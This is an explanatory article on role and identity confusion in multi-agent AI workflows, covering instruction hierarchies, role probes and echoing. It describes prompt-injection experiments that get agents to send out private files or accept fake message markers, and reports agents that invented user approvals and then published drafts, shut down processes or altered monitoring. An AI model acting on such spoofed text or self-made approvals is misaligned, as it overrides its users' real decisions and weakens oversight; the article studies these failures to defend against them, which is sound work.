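# Preventing role and identity confusion among AI agents in orchestrated workflows

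## Roles, identity and authority in a team of AI agents

In an orchestrated workflow, several AI agents carry out a job under central direction. A coordinator, usually one of the agents but sometimes an ordinary program, divides the job, assigns the parts and accepts the results. The other agents, called workers, each do one part. Such teams are still most familiar from programming. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found that companies rarely connect agents on purpose, and that coding tools that start several workers at once are an exception. Role confusion occurs when the workflow gives an agent one role, but that agent, another agent or the software acts as if the first agent had a different one.

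Suppose a coordinator assigns a worker to repair the tests for a login page. The worker repairs them, reports back and stops. Ten minutes later, another worker's delayed message, a question about what is left to do, wakes it. Its context contains its own report that the login work is complete, this new question, and the whole plan, which the coordinator pasted in at the start as background. The worker picks two open items from the plan, gives one to the worker that asked and the other to a third worker, and tells both to report to it. But the real coordinator is still running and has already given those two items to another worker.

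The case is invented, but the documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, describes the same behavior. A finished worker that receives a message from another agent restarts automatically with its full history, including its earlier reasoning and results. This lets it handle a follow-up question without starting from nothing, but it also means that a finished worker may not stay inactive.

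### How an agent runs

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. In each round, the model produces text, some of which may request an action. The software, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result to the model for the next round. The harness also builds the model's input and passes messages between agents. A request for an action is a tool call, which the model writes in a fixed format. A tool call can read a file, send a message or start another agent.

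At each step, a model works from its context, which is all the text it has available. An agent's role is therefore given mostly as sentences in the context, such as "you are a worker, do this part and report back", among thousands of others. The harness also labels each piece of the context with a message role that shows where it came from. The usual message roles are system (standing instructions), user (requests), assistant (the model's own earlier output) and tool (results of tool calls). None of the four means "another agent", so a harness has to convey that in some other way. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Claude Code tells the receiving agent that a message came from another session and not from the user.

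In a handoff, one agent passes a task to another, along with some or all of its history. The amount of history matters a good deal for roles. A Claude Code worker normally starts with a fresh context and a short description of its task. Claude Code also offers a "fork", a worker that starts with a copy of the main agent's entire conversation, including everything that put the main agent in charge.

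An agent can be called "wrong" about its role when its text and tool calls fit a role other than the one it holds. This describes the agent's output and doesn't claim that the agent understands anything as a person would. Reid and colleagues use words like "plans" in the same way.

### Role, identity and authority

An agent's role is its job in the workflow, such as coordinator, worker or reviewer. Its identity is which particular running agent it is. Reid and colleagues count every running instance as a separate agent, even when several run from one specification, so two workers with identical instructions have the same role but different identities. An agent's authority is the set of actions the system will carry out when that agent asks for them.

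The woken worker responds under its own name and describes the login repairs accurately, so it has its identity right, but it gets its role wrong. Its authority is separate from both and depends on what the harness permits. In OpenClaw, a system for running agents, an agent that may direct others gets tools for starting them and checking on them, while an agent at the lowest permitted level does not. A worker at that level would still be unable to start other agents if it claimed to be the coordinator.

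An agent can also know its own role but be wrong about its teammates or its authority. When a user reopens a saved Claude Code session, the team's lead (Anthropic's word for the coordinator) is still the lead, but it may try to message workers that no longer exist. A lead that knows its role and its team can still overestimate its authority, for example by telling a worker that the user has approved a risky command. The worker's permission request stays open, because Anthropic doesn't let any agent's message count as the user's approval.

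*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar separation to the whole system. Each agent has its own role prompt, while a separate coordination layer determines which agents may message each other and which may make decisions. Under this design, a muddled prompt changes what an agent requests but not what the system allows. This holds only if software enforces the coordination layer, not if the layer is just more instructions to the agents.

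The boundaries between roles can also be flexible. In *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), the leader sets goals, divides and assigns the work, and settles conflicts, while workers typically follow its directions. But the survey adds that well-designed systems let workers refine their tasks when they learn something new. In Claude Code's agent teams, a worker that has finished a task may pick the next free one from a shared list without asking anyone. In a stricter workflow, that worker would be taking over part of the coordinator's role. Whether an agent has confused its role therefore depends on the workflow's rules, and if those rules are vague, some cases will be impossible to classify.

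### Four forms of role confusion

The mistake can come from the agent itself, another agent, the software, or two agents holding a role meant for one.

An agent can be wrong about its own role. A user of the coding tool Cursor described examples in the forum thread *Web triggered agents spawning incorrect subagents*. The user's coordinator ran a plan in phases, with a separate worker for each. One worker was supposed only to check whether the plan was ready to start, and another only to tidy the workspace, under a written rule against editing source files. Both sometimes started implementing the entire plan. Cursor's staff reviewed the runs and replied that the harness had started the right workers with the right instructions, but that the model had not followed them. They explained that a worker saw only its instructions and the plan, and that the boundaries between phases were "more like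 soft hints than a hard wall".

The user tightened the instructions, but the problem recurred. This time the user noticed that only the first and last workers in a run misbehaved, and began to suspect that their instructions had never loaded. Staff called this a strong clue and passed the runs on for a check of the server logs, but the thread does not establish the cause. If the user was right, the software caused the later failures, and the model did what it could without its instructions. The workers' behavior alone does not show whether they ignored their instructions or never received them.

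Coordinators also drift from their roles. In *How to Curb GPT's Ambition to Become a Leader*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user described a three-tier team whose main agent was supposed to activate the others and watch for problems, but it kept assigning them tasks however often the user rewrote the instructions. One reply argued that the instructions contradicted themselves, because starting an agent requires sending it a first message, which is already a task. The reply also pointed out that "main agent" sounds like a supervisor. The evidence is only one user's anecdote and a stranger's diagnosis, but the diagnosis is plausible, and it makes the person who defined the role partly responsible for the error. Anthropic warns of the opposite error, in which the lead agent starts doing the workers' tasks itself instead of waiting for them.

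An agent can also be wrong about who it is dealing with. In the login case, the worker that accepts a task from its fellow worker has misjudged the sender, not its own role. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list a broader failure in which agents act on false assumptions about what other agents know, aim for or will do. Sometimes a label is enough to mislead an agent. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, found that coordinators obtained a risky worker's response nearly three times as often after the labels showing each worker's model family were swapped.

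Software can record the wrong thing about an agent, or send a message to the wrong one, even when every model involved behaves well. Artemonim, in *Subagents false complete*, reported that Cursor's main chat could show a worker as completed while it was still running, and staff reproduced the fault. Claude Code had a similar fault before version 2.1.205. A worker that resumed after finishing kept its old "completed" or "failed" status while it worked, so the task list would have shown the login worker as done while it was giving orders. If a new agent takes a name that an earlier one used, a message for the earlier agent can reach the new one instead. Since version 2.1.199, Claude Code has checked for this and refused to send the message.

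Finally, two agents can hold a role meant for one. For instance, if something restarts a coordinator that was merely slow, both copies may have good grounds for acting as coordinator, and inspecting either one alone would reveal nothing odd. Engineers use the term split-brain when two parts of a system each act as the only leader. Claude Code's agent teams prevent one cause of this by keeping the main session as lead for its whole lifetime, and nobody can promote a worker or transfer the leadership. The Cursor user tried something similar for a single power, with an instruction that only one named worker could commit code or open a request to merge it. That instruction was also prompt text, so it relied on agents following their prompts, which they had already failed to do.

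One form of confusion can lead to another. The login worker first mistakes itself for the coordinator, the other agents then believe it, and the team ends up with two coordinators in practice.

Nobody has a good figure for how common role and identity confusion is among AI agents. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) examined 944 closed problem reports about agents working together, drawn from 22,848 reports across 21 open-source projects. Role problems made up 3.8% of the 944: 30 errors in assigning a role and 6 wrong role labels in logs or chat histories. This share measures what people reported, not how often runs go wrong, and the researchers recorded only one problem per report. An agent that took over another agent's task could easily appear in their data as a coordination fault, a category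 nearly six times as large.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 1,702 recorded runs in which the way the agents were organised caused a failure or made it worse. Assigned roles, permissions, access to context or the division of labour contributed in 393 of these runs. A moderator or supervisor that chose badly, left a conflict unresolved or amplified an error contributed in 1,379 (a run can count under both). Much of the larger group is probably agents doing their proper jobs badly, which is a serious problem but not role or identity confusion.

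### What the error costs

Duplicated work is the mildest result of role confusion. Rehman and colleagues counted 62 reports of faults in coordination and handoffs, the most frequent type in the largest category of their sample. They list duplicated work among the usual effects, along with delays and unfinished tasks.

Role confusion can also end work too early. The coordinator should decide when the whole job is done, but a worker that mistakes finishing its own part for finishing the job can stop the run while other parts are unfinished. Early stopping is weak evidence of role confusion, though. Rehman and colleagues trace it to faulty orchestration in general, and Anthropic notes that a genuine lead agent sometimes declares the team finished while tasks remain.

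Unauthorised actions are worse, and a confused worker can cause them without having the coordinator's permissions, by asking an agent that has them. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for an agent that has a permission and complies with a request from an agent that lacks it, treating the request as legitimate. Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents particularly prone to this, because training generally does not teach models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

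Working out afterwards what happened is also difficult because the evidence is scattered across the contexts of several agents. If those agents act through a shared account, or the log identifies three identical workers only as "worker", investigators may attribute an action to the wrong agent and waste time rewriting its instructions. Reid and colleagues recommend lasting identifiers for individual running agents, since an identifier for the agent type or model cannot distinguish identical workers.

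### The database example

A company wants to move three services, which are separate programs that share data, to a new database. Coordinator C1 directs the job. Workers W1, W2 and W3 each change the code of one service so that it reads from and writes to the new database. Each worker may edit and test its own copy of the code, and it reports to the coordinator when it has finished.

Only the coordinator may merge a worker's changes into the shared version of the code or start the deployment that puts that version into live use. This rule exists because the services depend on one another's data. If one went live early, it would write new records to a database that the other two did not yet read.

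C1, W1, W2 and W3 are identities, and coordinator and worker are roles. The power to merge and deploy is authority. In this workflow it belongs to the coordinator role, which one agent holds at a time. If another agent properly took over from C1, it would gain that authority and C1 would lose it.

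## How a language model judges who wrote a message

When a report from W2 reaches C1, the model that runs C1 receives it as part of one long sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), not as a separate object with a sender attached. The sequence also contains the standing instructions, the user's request and C1's own earlier output. A short tag at the start of each piece gives its message role.

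Role tags are hard to forge because modern software marks where each message starts and ends with special tokens that only the software can insert. If a web page contains the text of one of these markers, the software turns it into ordinary tokens. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a model could therefore find the source of any passage by going back to the last special token before it and reading the role name that follows that token. A two-layer network could do this, and current models have far more layers.

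But training doesn't force a model to learn that rule. In ordinary conversations, user text looks like requests and tool output looks like data, so a model that guessed the source from the style would nearly always be right. So would a model that looked for anything resembling a tag. Edelman and colleagues argue that these shortcuts fail only on unusual input, which may be rare in the training data.

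### The instruction hierarchy

The source of a message matters because developers train models to give some sources more weight than others. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, under which a model should follow the system message over the user, and the user over tool output, when instructions conflict. Earlier training had taught models to follow instructions but not which ones to follow. The idea has since become standard, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats several kinds of attack on models as failures to follow this ranking.

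A model can break the hierarchy by ranking the sources wrongly, or by ranking them correctly but attributing a message to the wrong one. These two errors often produce output that looks the same.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how much a message's role affects which instructions a model follows. They gave 14 open-weight models sets of incompatible instructions, such as five ways of writing the same field name, and used code to check which instruction each of nearly 1.9 million replies followed. They kept the wording fixed and varied its position, message role and label. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed an operator's policy less often when it was the first line of the real system message than when the same labelled text was in a user message. (For one family of models, the real message was a developer message,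 its nearest equivalent.) The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with extended reasoning on or off.

Order also mattered a great deal. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the instructions were in separate messages. By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.9% of the replies that chose between two instructions mentioned the conflict. The largest model tested had 122 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may do better. The study measures which instruction a model follows, so it can't show whether the model misidentified the source.

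### Role probes

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses probes to study how language models judge who wrote a message. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a token, in this case its message role, from the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes that token.

Ye and colleagues trained such a probe on passages of web text that were neither requests nor answers. They wrapped each passage in five different tags in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The reasoning tag marks the working-out that many models write before they answer. Because the words were identical under all five tags, the probe could learn only how the tag itself changed the activations, whereas a probe trained on ordinary conversations could succeed just by recognising style. For a token *t* with activations *h*, the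 trained probe gives a probability for each role. P(reasoning | *h*) then measures how strongly the model represents that token as part of its own reasoning.

The researchers first applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, run through gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning, while the user's questions scored 3% and the model's answers 5%. When they removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%, although a probe that detected only tags should no longer have recognized it. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside user tags, which labeled all of it as the user's writing. The reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

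The gardening test used only one chat, so Ye and colleagues ran a similar test on 200 real conversations and four models. They put user-written text inside tool tags, which is roughly what happens when an agent reads a web page that contains an instruction. The text still scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and never more than 20% as tool output.

They call this "role confusion" too, but their roles are message roles such as user and tool, not jobs such as coordinator and worker.

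Ye and colleagues next tested whether the measurement predicted an agent's behavior. The agent had to summarise a web page in which they had planted a request to send a private file to an outside server. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which text from an outside source gets an agent to act on it. The researchers placed the same request in 212 different surroundings, some of which stated that the user had written what followed. In 1,000 trials, they scored how strongly the model represented the request as user text and recorded whether the agent sent the file. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest-scoring group. Surroundings that attributed the text to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the 5% with the highest scores.

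The surrounding text may have changed how persuasive the request was, as well as who seemed to have written it. Ye and colleagues partly address this by showing that the score still predicted success among trials that all claimed to quote the user. They also planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning. When they reworded it to keep the argument but remove the style, success fell from 61% to 10%, so the argument alone is unlikely to explain the original success rate. A cleaner test of cause would change the activations directly and leave the text unchanged.

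Later work supports the general finding but not its strongest form. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the probes to detect attacks in user messages on two other models and got scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal is useful but much weaker than the gardening example might suggest.

Edelman and colleagues disagree with Ye and colleagues about how much style explains. They asked models whether a snippet had come from a tool. In some conversations the snippet's content was misleading, and in others fake message markers surrounded it. Fake markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash but misleading content rarely did, whereas GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. When the researchers combined both tricks against agents that used tools, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate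 was 72.5%. Their setup let an attacker insert any text, though some real tools would filter it. The results still suggest that style is one misleading cue among several, and that its weight differs from model to model. Ye and colleagues had probed only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters.

### When Claude Code answered itself

All of those experiments involved an attacker, but models have also mistaken the source of text when there was no attacker. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) described asking Claude Code for the five worst errors in a draft article. It listed five, then wrote that the errors were intentional and should stay, told itself to deploy, and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, it said that Dwyer had written the message. In another session it asked whether to repeat a search for cheap flights, then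 answered its own question with thanks and a promise to check the missing routes by hand.

Other people reported similar behavior. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) added a case in April in which a user's agent told itself to shut down a processor and then attributed the order to the user. Another agent asked whether it should commit its work and took its own next words as approval. In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, Young reported that Claude Code, while checking on training runs in a loop, wrote itself messages that began with "Human" and changed its monitoring in response. This happened with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

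Dwyer blamed the harness, believing that it labelled the model's internal reasoning as user messages and that the model was only following those labels. In a later update, Dwyer questioned this explanation because readers had seen similar behavior in other products, including ChatGPT. Several had noticed it mostly in very long conversations, where agents also have other trouble keeping to their roles.

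There is decent evidence that harnesses get the source of a message wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic fixed a fault in Claude Code that treated messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input. Before the fix, such a message could count as the user's approval for a pending action. In July Anthropic changed the notices that Claude Code sends when a background task finishes, so they now state that no human input has occurred. According to the release note, this prevents agents from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". In one example under Young's post, a false approval came straight after a notice that a background agent had finished. Perhaps the notice arrived where a user's reply would normally be, and the model wrote the reply that seemed to belong there. This guess is consistent with the July change.

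Dwyer's original version of the theory fits the messages less well, because a model's private reasoning doesn't usually thank anyone for finding flights. These messages read like something a user would type, so the model must have written in a user's style, whatever label the harness then gave the text.

A case from Cursor shows both kinds of fault in one session. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user reported that an agent had offered several options, "chosen" one in the user's name and carried on. Cursor's staff confirmed that their software had been inserting a line telling the model to continue an interrupted reply, even when the reply was complete. They also confirmed that the model had been writing the tags that normally surround a user's input, which could make its output look like a real user message. The model was again Opus 4.7,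 but the harness was from a different company. Staff later said that the first fault was much less common in newer versions and that they were still tracking the second.

A mixed explanation therefore seems most likely. The model first writes something in the user's style, sometimes because the harness has put an automatic notice where a user would normally speak. Then it acts on those words as if the user had sent them. The findings of Ye and colleagues could explain this second step even if every label were correct. But Ye and colleagues did not probe Claude, and none of these reports includes the full record of labels the model received, which would quickly settle individual cases.

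Anthropic's July change is the closest thing to a fix, though the note gives no cause and doesn't mention Dwyer. Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, does treat hallucinated inputs as a behavior of the model itself. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 hallucinates inputs less often than earlier models, but is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify.

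Developers can also now give automatic notices a better label. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains how a harness can add a system message partway through a conversation, so notices don't have to arrive as user text. However, two of the smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, can give such a message too little authority. Their training against prompt injection can make them treat a genuine system message as untrusted, and ignore it, if it comes right after a tool result.

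### What this means for a team of agents

None of these studies tested whether a model can tell a coordinator's message from a worker's, so applying their findings about message roles to agents' jobs is an inference.

Suppose W2 finishes its service and sends C1 a report that ends with "All three services are ready. Merge the changes and start the deployment." W3 is still working, and W2 has seen only its own service, so it should have reported only that one as done. But the message sounds like a go-ahead from the person in charge, and C1 has the authority to act on it. If C1's model gives as much weight to style as the models in these experiments did, C1 may start the deployment even though no one has attacked the system.

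Likewise, a message to W1 that begins "I am the coordinator" does not prove who wrote it. The real coordinator could have written that sentence, but so could W2, or W2 could have copied it from a web page. Yet in the trials by Ye and colleagues, a bare statement of this kind was among the most effective ways to make text register as the user's.

Better perception of message roles would solve only part of this, because no role stands for another agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a worker in Claude Code receives the coordinator's instruction in place of the user message, so the task looks fully authorised. If a harness delivered messages from other workers in the same way, a model that read every tag perfectly would still see messages from C1 and W2 under the same tag. The harness can add a label in words, and experiments by Laddha and colleagues suggest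 that models respond to labelled text, but any sender can imitate such a label.

At least one real incident comes close to this. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) cites a case, reported by OpenAI, in which some agents treated messages from other agents as permission to override system messages that contained security rules. Those agents may have identified the sender correctly but given it too much authority, which is a different mistake.

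### Models that keep sources apart

Most attempted fixes train the model harder on the hierarchy. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between system, developer, user and tool instructions, while another process kept generating new attacks against it. Across 16 tests, the model followed the hierarchy in 94.1% of cases, up from 84.1%. Unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of ability elsewhere. Despite this large improvement, an agent that handles hundreds of messages a day would still fail fairly often if its conflicts were as hard as those in the tests.

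Such training also has gaps. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* examined this training set and a similar one from NVIDIA, and found that both lacked conflicts in which the system message gives the model a task to perform on the user's message, while the user's message gives it a task to perform on the system message. The model has to distinguish the instruction from the material it applies to. A worker reviewing another worker's instructions faces much the same problem. The paper describes training two models on examples of these conflicts and recommends adding them, even though few real users write such requests.

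Edelman and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to resist misleading content and another to resist fake markers. Each did very well on new attacks of the type it had trained on, but training on fake markers gave no protection against misleading content. Training on misleading content helped slightly with a few fake markers, raising accuracy to 36.2% at best, and didn't help with markers in the model's own format.

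An experiment with a tiny model trained from scratch suggests why. After ordinary training, the model identified the sender by attending to nearby content. After training against misleading content, it used another shortcut, attending to the tags without distinguishing real ones from imitations.

Some researchers want to change how the model represents its input so that it doesn't have to infer the source. One approach adds a signal to every token that shows its message role, and another puts the roles in separate streams. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) combines such a signal with a limit on how much tokens from untrusted sources can influence the rest, and describes the result as an architectural guarantee. Edelman and colleagues note that researchers reported better resistance to attacks for several earlier designs of this general type, but that nobody had tested those designs against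 fake markers, the most important test here.

The theoretical case for such designs is reasonable, with one reservation. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that position encodes where a token is, not where it came from, and that an attacker can copy any marker made of ordinary text. By this argument, a label of origin would work if users could not write it and it stayed attached to each token through every layer. The paper cites ASIDE, an existing design that represents instructions and data differently from the first layer onwards, as an early example. The reservation is that outsiders already cannot write real special tokens. Edelman and colleagues show that a model could use these tokens reliably, so the failures they measured come from what models learn and don't prove that the task is impossible.

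Another option is to monitor the model for mistakes without changing it. The software that builds the input always has a record of each piece's true message role, so it can compare that record with the role a probe reads from the model's activations. Edelman and colleagues trained such probes on conversations made of random tokens, which have no style for the probes to learn from. The probes separated clean conversations from attacked ones almost perfectly, and did better than probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues. Asking the model who sent each passage also worked, but it failed when the planted text included an instruction about how to answer. The probes still worked on that text. However, they detect only attacks that imitate another message role, and they need access to the model's activations, which a company renting a model from a provider doesn't normally have.

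A company can use the harness's record without any such access. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that a model that infers a command's authority from its content can always be fooled by an imitation, so software outside the model should track where each command came from and decide whether to carry it out. In the database example, the harness's record shows that W2 sent the report. If the harness required the user's approval before any deployment, it could block C1's request however convincing W2's last sentence was.

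## How an agent drops its role during a conversation

Even when the harness records every sender correctly, an agent can gradually stop following its role, which researchers call drift. Drift can happen without an attacker, and often no single message marks where it began.

A harness usually states an agent's role once, at the start of the context. The model sees that statement again at every step, but the conversation after it keeps growing. If the role description is 200 tokens long and each exchange with another agent adds 300, the description makes up about 8% of the text after eight exchanges and less than 1% after a hundred. These figures only illustrate the imbalance, because a model doesn't weigh text purely by length. The other agent's messages also give the model many examples of how that agent talks, and language models are very good at continuing a pattern in their context.

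### Role flipping in CAMEL

An early report came from CAMEL, a 2023 framework in which two agents solved a task by talking to each other. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) describes a "user" agent that assigned tasks and an "assistant" agent that completed them, so the two were roughly a coordinator and one worker. CAMEL's developers found that the assistant sometimes started giving the instructions, which they called role flipping.

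The agents' prompts were meant to prevent them from flipping roles. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reprints the assistant's prompt, which includes the lines "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" The user agent's prompt also includes "Never flip roles!"

CAMEL's message format made some role flips easy to detect. The user agent was supposed to write "Instruction:" and the assistant "Solution:", so *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) looked for either label coming from the wrong agent. The check takes little compute, but it would miss an agent that gives orders without the label.

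### Echoing between buyers and sellers

The most detailed study of the problem is *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), from Salesforce. It defines echoing as an agent abandoning its assigned role and adopting its partner's language, viewpoint or aims.

In most of the conversations the researchers ran, a customer agent negotiated with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. Each agent had its own instructions, tools and private scoring rule, and received only the text of the other's messages. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer with three of the seller, for 66 configurations. Many of the 22 were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Including a fourth domain, a consultation between a doctor and a patient, they ran more than 2,500 conversations.

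OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each whole conversation using a description of the two roles. It decided whether either agent had written a message that belonged to the other's role and, if so, which agent did it and where it first happened. The researchers included only conversations that ended successfully, about 93% of the total. Human reviewers checked 150 of the sales conversations and agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of them. On a shared sample, however, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46%. Because the rate depends on the judge, the differences between the tested models are probably more trustworthy than any single rate.

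Echoing rates in the three sales domains ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations whatever it was buying, while GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. GPT-4o went from 17% when buying supplies to 58% when buying a car. Size didn't explain the pattern, since Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, averaged only 11.5%.

Extra reasoning made little difference. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't, and raising reasoning effort from low to high changed the rate by 0.2 percentage points. Stronger prompts didn't solve the problem either. One version told the customer agent that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's success. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed about as often as before, and the results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

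Most models echoed less often in the medical consultations, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority helps both agents keep to their roles. If so, a definite chain of command might also help agents in a workflow. But Llama 3.1 8B echoed more often there, in 30% of consultations. The researchers also distinguish their agents, which have separate and partly competing interests, from teams with a shared goal and a central coordinator. Their rates show that echoing is common in one kind of conversation, but they don't measure how often it happens in orchestrated workflows.

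### A hotel booking that went wrong

In one of the published conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the customer and GPT-5 plays the hotel. The hotel agent offers a king room with breakfast and late checkout for $145, or for $140 if the customer confirms immediately. The customer agent takes the $140 offer and gives the name John Smith. It has acted as a customer up to this point.

The hotel agent confirms the reservation and lists the dates, the price and the extras. The customer agent then replies, "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" It repeats the details, says that the hotel looks forward to welcoming him and asks whether it can help with anything else. Nearly everything in this reply comes from the hotel agent's message.

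No harm resulted, because the booking was already complete and only the hotel agent had the tool for making one. In a car sale, the same slip can affect the outcome. The seller agent asks $35,500 for a car and another $500 for a backup camera. The customer agent answers as if it worked for the dealer, offering to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The customer agent still has no authority to set a price, but the seller agent does, and it accepts the offer and starts the paperwork.

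In the database example, W1 might respond to C1's approval of its work by approving the work too, which would be harmless. It would be harmful if W1 announced that deployment could begin and C1 then started it.

### Why echoing tends to come late

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, where a turn is one agent's complete reply. Shekkizhar and colleagues think the role statement may lose its influence as the context grows. That is plausible, but the stage of the conversation could also explain the timing. Most sales ended within ten turns, so at turn seven or eight the seller was often confirming the deal and thanking the buyer. The customer agent then has a complete, polished message in front of it and little left to negotiate. A longer conversation also gives an agent more opportunities to slip. Padding the early turns with neutral text, while leaving the negotiation unchanged, would help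 separate the effect of context length from that of the conversation's stage, but the researchers didn't do this.

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) offers three explanations for echoing. A model may misread which side of the transcript is its own. Its training as a helpful assistant may cause it to revert to giving help when its role is to ask for it. Once one agent slips, the slip becomes part of both agents' contexts and can make further slips more likely.

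The explanation from training fits the Salesforce finding that customers echoed more than sellers in every sales domain. If it is right, a coordinator in a workflow will tend to fall back into doing the work itself, which is the error Anthropic warns about in its lead agents. It doesn't explain why CAMEL's assistants started giving orders, since their training should have kept them following orders. Imitation of their partners is a better explanation for that behavior.

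### Restating the role in every reply

The most effective remedy in the Salesforce study was changing the format of the agents' messages. Each reply had to contain one field with a short description of the agent's own role and another with the message. The software passed only the message to the other agent. With this format, echoing fell to 9%.

This is a real improvement, but it was not a drop from 70% to 9%, because the test excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had produced the highest rates. The researchers tested the format on 24 configurations of GPT and Claude Sonnet models, and left out the Gemini models because of problems with tools and structured output.

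The judge, GPT-4o, still found an echo in 9% of completed conversations, or about one in eleven. Some of these may be false alarms, since the manual review found no echoing in about 13% of the conversations GPT-4o had flagged, and that share could be higher where real cases are rarer. But GPT-4o also flagged fewer conversations than any other judge, so the true rate could be above 9%. If the 9% rate applied to the database example, and W1, W2 and W3 each had one such conversation with C1, at least one of the three conversations would contain an echo about a quarter of the time.

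The format also doesn't guarantee that the role field is right. A worker that has drifted from its role could write "coordinator" there. It would be sensible for a harness to compare the field with its own record and reject a mismatch, but this check would still miss a worker that correctly writes "worker" and then gives orders in the message.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried reminding agents of their roles every few turns, but this failed. Their software added the reminder to the agent's own last message in the history, so it looked like something the agent had written. One customer agent confirmed a booking as if it were the hotel, then copied the reminder into its reply, ending with "You are a customer agent." This result is stronger evidence against that placement than against reminders in general. A reminder in a system message might work better, but the researchers didn't test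 one.

### Relabelling the conversation

Luo and Laban changed how the conversation history identifies its speakers. Their test conversations paired a client, who had a personal problem, with a responder, who listened and replied. When echoing occurred, the client typically began giving advice. One client asked for help with its finances, then in its next message asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?"

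Their software stores the conversation as a list of pairs (*s*, *c*), where *s* is the speaker and *c* is what that speaker said. Before agent *i* replies, the software copies the list for that agent and replaces *s* with SELF wherever *s* = *i* and with PARTNER everywhere else. The words and their order stay the same. The experiments used only two agents, but with more, each partner could have its own label, so C1's copy would label W1, W2 and W3 separately.

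The researchers compared this with an ordinary labelled history in nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. Human raters found echoing in 9% to 82% of the ordinary conversations, depending on the pairing, and in none of the relabelled ones. An AI judge, however, flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations. By its count, the rate fell in eight of the nine pairings and rose from 4% to 7% in the other. It is therefore more certain that relabelling greatly reduced echoing than that it eliminated it.

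Relabelling might not have stopped the Salesforce agents from echoing. Each agent already had its own version of the history, with its own messages under the assistant label, and still echoed. The plain words SELF and PARTNER may help where the standard message roles don't, or the two sets of conversations may be too different to compare.

Luo and Laban confirm that echoing occurs in more than one laboratory's set-up. But neither study covers the strongest models of 2026, so how often those models echo is still unknown. GPT-5's low rates give some reason to expect improvement, but it can't be assumed because rates vary widely between models of the same generation.

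### What transcript studies count

Other researchers sort the failures in recorded runs into categories. The best known scheme is MAST, introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Its category "disobey role specification" covers agents that do not keep to the responsibilities and limits of their role and may end up behaving like another agent. This category accounted for 1.5% of the failures in 1,642 recorded runs, most of them labelled by a model.

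In one case from ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company, an agent ended a discussion without the consent of the agent playing the chief executive. Changes to ChatDev's roles and workflow raised its success rate by 9.4%. This suggests that even a rare type of failure can be worth fixing, though better role-keeping may not account for all of the gain.

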